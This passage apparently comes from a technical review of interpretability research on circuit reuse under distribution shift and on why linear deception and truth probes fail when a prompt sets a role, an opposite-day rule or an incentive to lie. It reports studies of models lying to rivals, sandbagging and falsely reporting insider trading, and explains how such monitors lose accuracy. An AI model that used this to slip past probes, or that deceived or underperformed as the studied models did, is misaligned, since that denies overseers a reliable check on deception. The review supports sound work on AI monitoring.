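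In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the full circuits and the much smaller set of edges common to all five conditions.

A related test by Makou and colleagues gave a less clear result. They took the edges common to all conditions and added one band's "specific" edges, defined as those found in a single condition. Accuracy rose almost as much on other bands as on the band itself, by 73.3 points compared with 75.6 in the largest model. However, these gains match the entire gap between the common set and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore seem to include some that several bands share, which would make their usefulness on other bands less surprising.

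The researchers also used activation patching to swap the residual stream at the final token between inputs from different bands. After swaps at the best layer, the four larger models gave the target of the input the vector came from at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. This shows that the bands represent the answer in the same form. It is weaker evidence that earlier layers find the answer in the same way across bands, because the best layer in two of these models was the last or second-to-last, where the vector may already contain the answer.

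A control experiment shows that the main tests can detect separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. In six of them, removing attention heads in the upper three layers impaired only the copying, while removing the feedforward blocks there impaired only the memorised answers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the components specific to one rule did not help with the other.

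A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found the split between structure and function. Makou and colleagues did not examine individual token positions or features within a component, so a model could still process rare tokens differently at that level.

Rare tokens did change one aspect of how the models used their layers. With the logit lens, predictions for common tokens settled about 61% to 72% of the way through the layers, while predictions for rare tokens settled at 78% to 90%. The delay grew from 6% of the depth in the smallest model to 29%, or about seven layers, in the largest. It persisted with a version of the lens calibrated for each layer. The required computation was the same for all frequency bands, and the larger models' accuracy was at least 92.9% in each. This suggests that less familiar inputs can delay a readable answer even when the circuits remain interchangeable.

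### Certified circuits on shifted images

If discovery is unstable, one remedy is to keep only the components that it selects consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example from the discovery data with a set probability, repeat the search on 1,000 such samples, and keep a component only if nearly all the searches select it. For images, they delete 60% on average and require a component to be selected more than 95% of the time, with an allowance for sampling error. The choice of components is then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, not to change under up to r additions, deletions or replacements of images, where

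r = ⌊log(1.5 − 0.95) / log 0.6⌋ = ⌊1.17⌋ = 1

The guarantee thus covers a change to one image in the discovery data. It doesn't cover distribution shift, which has to be tested separately.

The main image experiments use two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with a vision transformer in an appendix. Anani and colleagues found a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes using ordinary images and tested it on shifted images of the same class. These are the results for ResNet-101:

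| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% |

Each circuit is scored only on images of its own class, so the 94% accuracy on ImageNet-A does not show that the network contains an equally accurate recogniser that the other components obstruct. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Removing components that favour other classes makes the right answer more likely, much as removing the signal from the second "Mary" helped the indirect-object circuit. Measuring how often each circuit wrongly predicts its own class on images of other classes would show how much of the gain comes from this. The researchers also report each circuit at the size that gave the highest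 accuracy on the test data, which is a form of oracle selection.

Their test of structure is more relevant to reuse. They searched for circuits again on the shifted images and compared them with the originals. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, particularly on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, overlap varied widely between classes for both methods. Some increase in overlap is expected because certification discards components whose selection is unstable. But certification tests stability only on ordinary images, so the higher overlap on shifted images is evidence that part of each circuit carries over.

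The language experiments use GPT-2 small. The best certified circuit needed 12.9% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy on the original indirect-object prompts and 48.7% on shifted prompts. A small circuit can therefore work on the original prompts but omit connections that matter on shifted ones, as the circuit from the 2023 paper did.

### Induction heads after a change of training corpus

The highest overlap comes from a study of training data, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). It tracked induction heads in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained first on FineWeb and then on OpenWebText. Induction heads help a model continue repeated sequences by looking back to an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to the token that followed it.

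A head counted as part of the circuit if it gave the relevant token at least 50 times the attention the token would get if attention were spread evenly, which is about 20% of the head's attention in a 256-token sequence. The same five heads, four in layer 8 and one in layer 7, met this threshold at the end of both training stages, so the overlap was 1.00.

The experiment involves a mild shift during continued training and doesn't test how a fixed model handles unfamiliar inputs. As Xu notes, both corpora are English web text, the second stage was short (about 0.5 billion tokens), and the model was already well trained when the data changed. The comparison also relies on attention patterns. Xu's ablations after the first stage showed that three of the five heads mattered for predicting repeated sequences, but Xu reports no such ablation after the second.

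The stability probably comes largely from the starting weights. Xu also trained a smaller model from six random seeds on the same data and found that the runs relied on different sets of heads to retrieve a code word. A model trained from scratch on OpenWebText might likewise have used different induction heads that did the same thing. Continued training starts with heads that already work, so there is little pressure to shift their function to other heads.

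### What overlap can establish

Overlap between the circuits found on clean and shifted inputs is hard to interpret without two baselines. Repeated searches on the same inputs show how low overlap can fall when the mechanism hasn't changed, and comparing circuits for different tasks shows how high it can be anyway. According to Makou and colleagues, a 2024 study found that the circuits for the indirect-object task and a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. A similar overlap between clean and shifted inputs would therefore be weak evidence that the model reuses the same circuit.

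Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, build such a comparison into their score for image classifiers. They find a circuit for every class in each of two domains, such as photographs and sketches, and calculate

score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

If matching pairs, such as the two dog circuits, have an average similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs average 0.3, the score is 0.5. If mismatched pairs also average 0.8, the score is 0, because the similarity doesn't depend on the class.

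Across 48 networks on PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unseen styles, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a standard measure of similarity between hidden vectors. This suggests that networks whose circuits change less across styles also generalise better. However, the 48 networks include four architectures, one of them a vision transformer, and part of the correlation could come from differences between architectures. Pooling different models can be very misleading. When Makou and colleagues pooled their five models, circuit size had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of edges common to all conditions, but the average correlation within a model was 0.01. Banerjee and colleagues' result is also about which networks generalise, so it doesn't show whether a particular network reuses a circuit on a particular input.

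Two circuits can also contain the same heads but connect them differently, which node overlap ignores. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions rose by 85 percentage points in the largest model. A head can also keep the same role but receive different information. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the name mover heads of the indirect-object circuit carried different internal signals for different prompt templates. If so, the same components behaved differently, which overlap alone would not show.

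High overlap is therefore compatible with either of the first two possibilities, and low overlap doesn't establish the third. Evidence that the model uses different components has to come from interventions like those in the two-rule control, where removing one group of components damaged one kind of answer but not the other. Evidence that the components do the same job requires that circuits transfer without overshooting the full model, and that signals from familiar and shifted inputs can replace each other at intermediate steps as well as at the end.

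Most of this work also leaves out the cases where a shift harms performance most. Rai and colleagues include only tasks that a model performs reasonably well, because a circuit is meant to explain something the model can do. Makou and colleagues could not find a circuit for copying in reverse order because the model they tested got every example wrong. Wang and colleagues avoided this limit in their two-hop experiments by tracing questions that the model got wrong, and found that it still reused the first half of its usual method.

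## When a probe fails: moved representations or a misfitted probe

Several research groups have proposed using linear probes to monitor language models, for instance by flagging statements that a model represents as false. Such a probe may work well on ordinary questions but fail when the prompt gives the model a role to play or an incentive to lie. One explanation is representation drift, where the model encodes the same content in a different direction or region. Another is misfit, where the probe learned a cue that correlated with truth in its training data but no longer does. Better training data can repair a misfitted probe, but after drift a fixed probe may be useless however carefully it was fitted.

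### How a probe learns the wrong cue

Suppose a layer's vector for a statement is (t, 2c), where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and c is 1 if the statement complies with the user's request and −1 if it doesn't. In the training data users always want the truth, so c = t and the layer produces only (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Any probe whose weights satisfy w_1 + 2w_2 = 1 then gives the right scores. Regularisation favours small weights, and the smallest solution is (1, 2)/5, which takes four-fifths of its score from compliance.

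Now the user asks for lies, so c = −t. A true statement becomes (1, −2) and scores (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, while a false one scores 0.6. The probe gets every statement wrong, although the first entry still represents truth exactly as before.

The result depends on how strong the compliance signal is. If the vector is (t, ac), where a is the strength of that signal, the smallest probe is (1, a)/(1 + a²), and a true statement in the shifted data scores (1 − a²)/(1 + a²). This score is negative only if a is greater than 1. The same training data can therefore give a working probe at one layer and a reversed probe at another where the compliance signal is stronger.

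Drift can look identical. If the vector is (t, 0) in ordinary text and (−t, 0) in the new context, the probe (1, 0) also gets every statement wrong. Fitting new probes helps to separate the cases:

| What has happened | Old probe on new inputs | New probe fitted on new inputs | One probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is gone | fails | fails | fails on new inputs |
| Truth has reversed direction | fails | works | fails |
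| Truth has moved to another direction | fails | works | can work |
| The old probe relied on a cue | fails | works | works |

A joint probe that works in both contexts rules out a simple reversal of the truth direction, but the representation may still have moved in other ways. For example, if truth is encoded as (t, 0) in one context and (0, t) in the other, a probe with weights (1, 1) works in both.

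### Drift while a model is still training

The clearest case of drift comes from changing the model's weights. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tracked probes as the model continued to train. Within 1,500 steps, their performance fell to near chance. Realigning the new vectors with the old ones restored it, so the information had moved but was still present. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing the vectors along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

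The paper also describes a training method after which freshly fitted probes were less accurate too, which is evidence that the representations no longer contained the information. Both results come from changes to the weights, not the input. During a conversation the weights stay fixed, so any drift in the representations has to come from the context.

### Factuality over the course of a conversation

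Lampinen, Li and colleagues looked for this kind of drift in Gemma 3 27B, Google's open-weight model, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They wrote yes/no questions with known answers and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the residual stream at the answer token, which let them see how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't have chosen.

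To find a factuality direction, they fitted a regularised logistic regression on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and held out 10% of them for testing. Let φ(q, a) be the regression's score for answer a to question q. The margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

summed over the questions. If the correct answer to one question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, that question adds 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it adds −2. A change that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out, so a negative margin means that the two answers have swapped places.

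In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of each real answer. After a few exchanges, the margin on held-out generic questions turned negative. A direction for ethical judgements flipped in the same way. They saw that such a direction might represent the answer the model is supposed to give, as in the compliance example. For the remaining experiments, they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, so the regression had to find a direction that worked with and without the instruction.

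They then replayed two written conversations as if Gemma had taken part. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but it turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
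|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The consciousness result depends on what counts as the correct answer to questions like "Do you experience qualia?", which is one reason for including the chakras conversation. Results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The 12-billion-parameter version showed a somewhat weaker effect and the 4-billion version showed little, perhaps because it is worse at using context.

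The generic questions kept their margin, so the whole factuality direction can't have reversed. Instead, particular statements moved along it. This is drift in the sense that the same content is now represented differently, but the results also fit a misfitted probe. The direction could represent what the current speaker would sincerely claim rather than what is true. The opposite-day control doesn't distinguish the two, because someone playing opposite day still believes the real answers. For a character who believes in chakras, sincere belief and truth differ, and only on questions about chakras.

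Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role-play. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with the role. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras moved the margin partway back, though it remained negative. Science-fiction stories, which the model presents openly as fiction, had much less effect. A stronger test of misfit would train one probe on questions about the topic, asked both before and after such conversations and labelled with their true answers, and then test it on a new topic. If the probe worked there, that would show that the representations still contained a direction for truth after the role-play.

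Probing a different layer doesn't avoid the reversal. Factuality became reliably decodable around layers 24 to 26 of Gemma's 62, or about 40% of the way up (the paper's main text says a third). The reversal was already present there and persisted through the later layers.

The researchers also steered the model by adding a direction to its vectors. With no preceding conversation, this pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same direction pushed it towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it still worked roughly as intended. So an intervention designed in one context can have the opposite effect in another. The experiment doesn't establish that the factuality direction causes the model's answers, because the researchers had to steer before the answer token and used a separate direction fitted there.

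### Truth and the expected answer

The same opposite-day problem arises in probes for deception. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

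The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5 and a complete reversal gives 0. With rivals, the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, so

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A truth score of 0.01 is therefore the same result as an expected-answer score of 0.99, and does not by itself show whether the model still represents the truth.

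Jayabahu compared probes fitted on ally trials with probes fitted on trials of both kinds. Some of the models had learned the game through rewards, while others only followed an instruction to deceive rivals. To keep the answer separate from the symbol that expresses it, each trial assigned new letters to 0 and 1. These are the results with rivals at the final layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
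|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so they were wrong about half the time but had not learned to lie. Their probes fitted on allies mostly still tracked the truth, which shows that aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one.

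These results favour a misfitted probe, because the final layer contained the true bit in a form that one linear probe could read with both allies and rivals. But the joint probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model may not have. The bit was written in the prompt, so the probe may have been reading a retained copy. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The joint probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so in this version it was not reading a copied token. However, Jayabahu's attempts to use reward to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit all failed.

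In a separate experiment, Jayabahu compared different probes on the same vectors, using Llama-3.1-8B and 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on ally trials for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe fitted on a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on every variant. On one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986 on identical vectors, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Much of the apparent drift therefore came from refitting the probe, so a low AUROC from a refitted probe is weak evidence that an instruction reversed the model's representation of truth.

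A fixed probe can fail even when the information is still decodable. When Jayabahu applied a joint probe from a game with a stated bit to one with an inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. The model may encode stated and inferred bits differently, or the original probe may have relied on a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu presents the study as a warning about interpreting low scores and doesn't claim that aliasing explains other researchers' failed probes.

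Although the joint probe read the truth well, adding its direction to the rewarded Gemma model's vectors made at most 2 in 1,000 of the model's answers to rivals truthful. In an instructed Gemma model, the ally probe's direction had a much larger effect than the joint probe's. The records behind these steering runs and the fixed-probe comparison are incomplete, so their exact figures are less certain than those in the table.

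### Probes for different kinds of lying

Joint fitting also made the probes work in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), but the result is harder to interpret. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying.

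One dataset covered sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to a science or mathematics question to match that of a user who claims expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements. Ying and colleagues count a true statement in this second dataset as a lie because the user expects a false one. A perfect probe for literal truth would therefore score 0, so a low score is not evidence that the model has stopped representing truth.

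A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. But the joint probe can't be detecting literal truth, because the labels for the dishonest role reverse it. Nor can it simply be detecting whether a statement meets the user's expectation, because a sycophantic lie meets it and a lie in the dishonest role doesn't. The probe may have combined several more specific directions, much as the direction (1, 1) works both before and after truth moves from one entry to another.

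Steering experiments give that reading some support. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with each direction and measured the ratio of the probability of correct answers to that of wrong ones. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the output. The effects are small, though, and the test used only factual questions, which may put a direction that also covers sycophancy at a disadvantage.

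They also found that the geometry of the probes almost perfectly predicts transfer. For probes w_A and w_B fitted on two datasets, they compute

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the compliance example, the probe fitted on ordinary statements is (1, 2)/5 and one fitted on the shifted statements is (1, −2)/5. Their cosine similarity is −0.6, but on shifted statements their scores are perfectly opposed, so the correlation is −1.

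Since w_B was fitted on the test dataset and is nearly always right there, a probe whose scores correlate with w_B's will usually be right too. So the 98% is unsurprising, and it doesn't explain why two probes differ. Calculating it also requires a probe that already works on the new data.

The study's best evidence for drift comes from comparing models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on four of the five truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the assistant versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other forms of untruth. However, they fitted separate probes for each model, and Jayabahu's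 experiment shows that refitting alone can produce large differences. Realigning the base and assistant models' vectors and applying one fixed probe to both would be a better test of drift.

### Repairing a probe without changing the model

If a probe fails because of its training data, more varied data should help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models that answered questions under an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter model was nearly perfect on ordinary answers, but its average AUROC fell to 0.485 when the model answered in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average on the other four was 0.983.

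Most of this recovery can't come from the added styles, because the layer also changed. The failed probe read layer 27 and the repaired one layer 34, where a probe trained without any extra styles already averaged about 0.92 across the eight styles. At layer 34, augmentation raised the score on the four unseen styles from 0.921 to 0.983. That improvement favours the misfitted-probe explanation, since the model and its vectors stayed the same. But scores for the 4-billion-parameter model without augmentation also rose between the two experiments, from 0.76 to 0.91, and Kumar mentions no change of layer there. Something else may therefore differ between the experiments.

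It is also doubtful that the repaired probe detects deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The original probe scored these examples as highly as successful lies. Kumar favours the explanation that the probes detect a deceptive system prompt, and that training on several styles makes them better at detecting it.

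Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, left the training examples alone and restricted which directions the probe could use. They trained on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and described each vector by its first 100 principal components. Then they searched for a small set of components on which a probe fitted only to the role-play data would transfer. The table gives AUROCs for two harder targets, false reports about insider trading and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms:

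| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With only 8 to 15 components on average, the role-play probe nearly matched probes trained on the targets. The signal was evidently available and the weights came entirely from role-play, but this is weaker evidence of misfit than it looks, because the search for components used labelled target examples. Among 100 components, some will happen to point the same way in both datasets, and a search can select them even if they have no common meaning. Testing on held-out target examples shows that such a match is stable within the target, but not why it exists.

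The language model's choices avoid this problem because it was given only the role-play examples that activated each component most and least, and judged whether the contrast between them was likely to apply elsewhere. The gain on insider trading is therefore good evidence that the original probe had relied on surface features of the role-play. The gain on sandbagging was small, so some of the probe's failure there could come from a real difference in how the probed model represents the two kinds of deception.

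### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes limited to a few recognisable SAE features transfer better than ordinary probes, which may fail because they mix many cues. It used eight datasets with changed inputs, such as prompts translated into other languages or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters. Probes on SAE features from Gemma-2-9B often generalised worse than plain logistic regression on the original vectors.

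The researchers first suspected that the SAE probes had picked up irrelevant features, so they asked another language model to rank the features by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. Some relevant features turned out to be too narrow. One that identified the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't activate on the translated phrase at all. A feature for the English phrase and one for the idea of a living room are indistinguishable in English training data, so a probe can suffer from aliasing even when its features have readable labels.

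*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found a similar gap on ordinary test data. The best SAE features recognised answerable questions with an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for linear probes. A few SAE features matched the linear probe on one of the shifted datasets.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes how a probe can fail on new combinations of concepts, even without drift or a misleading cue. A model may represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so different combinations of concepts can end up close together. As an extreme example, suppose three concepts add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) to a vector. Concepts 1 and 3 together give (0, 1), the same vector as concept 2 alone, so no probe can tell whether concept 1 is present. Training data that never paired concepts 1 and 3 would not reveal this problem. The paper finds that current SAEs also fail on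 such new combinations, and proposes better sparse coding as the remedy.

### Which layers give the most transferable probes

Probes from middle layers have the best record so far, but few researchers have compared layers directly under shift. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, about two-fifths of the way up, because probes there transferred best between the five kinds of statement. Yoo and Skapars also relied on Ying and colleagues' analysis, choosing layer 15 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B because it had the best transfer.

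Jayabahu's results give a reason to avoid the last layers. In the models where the final-layer ally-fitted probe had reversed, ally-fitted probes at earlier layers still identified the truth perfectly. In the compliance example, the signal for the expected answer may strengthen as the model prepares its output, raising *a* above 1 somewhere in the upper half of the layers. According to Jayabahu, Mallen and colleagues found in 2024 that middle-layer probes usually recover a model's knowledge even when the model gives a different answer.

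*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes predicting whether a model's answer is correct fail mostly in late layers. A small neural network probe was wrong 83.4% of the time there, and the paper takes this to rule out recovering the information with a non-linear probe. But reversing that probe's answers would make it right 83.4% of the time, so the late layers had not lost the information. The paper suggests that these layers may have committed to an output, compressed the inputs or drifted out of alignment with the early layers. All three explanations would be compatible with a reversed probe.

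Other results don't favor the middle layers. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, probes did better at layer 31 than at layer 20. Kumar's best layers on ordinary data ranged from 31% to 97% of the way up, and the confidence intervals for the best depth covered most of each network. Moving from layer 27 to layer 34 seemed to help greatly with new styles, but changing layers didn't help probes transfer between types of deception. When Kumar retrained those probes at the best layer for the target, average AUROC fell slightly, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter one. This comparison is uncertain, though, because its starting averages, 0.711 and 0.602, are well above the averages of the transfer scores they are meant to reproduce, 0.575 and 0.418.
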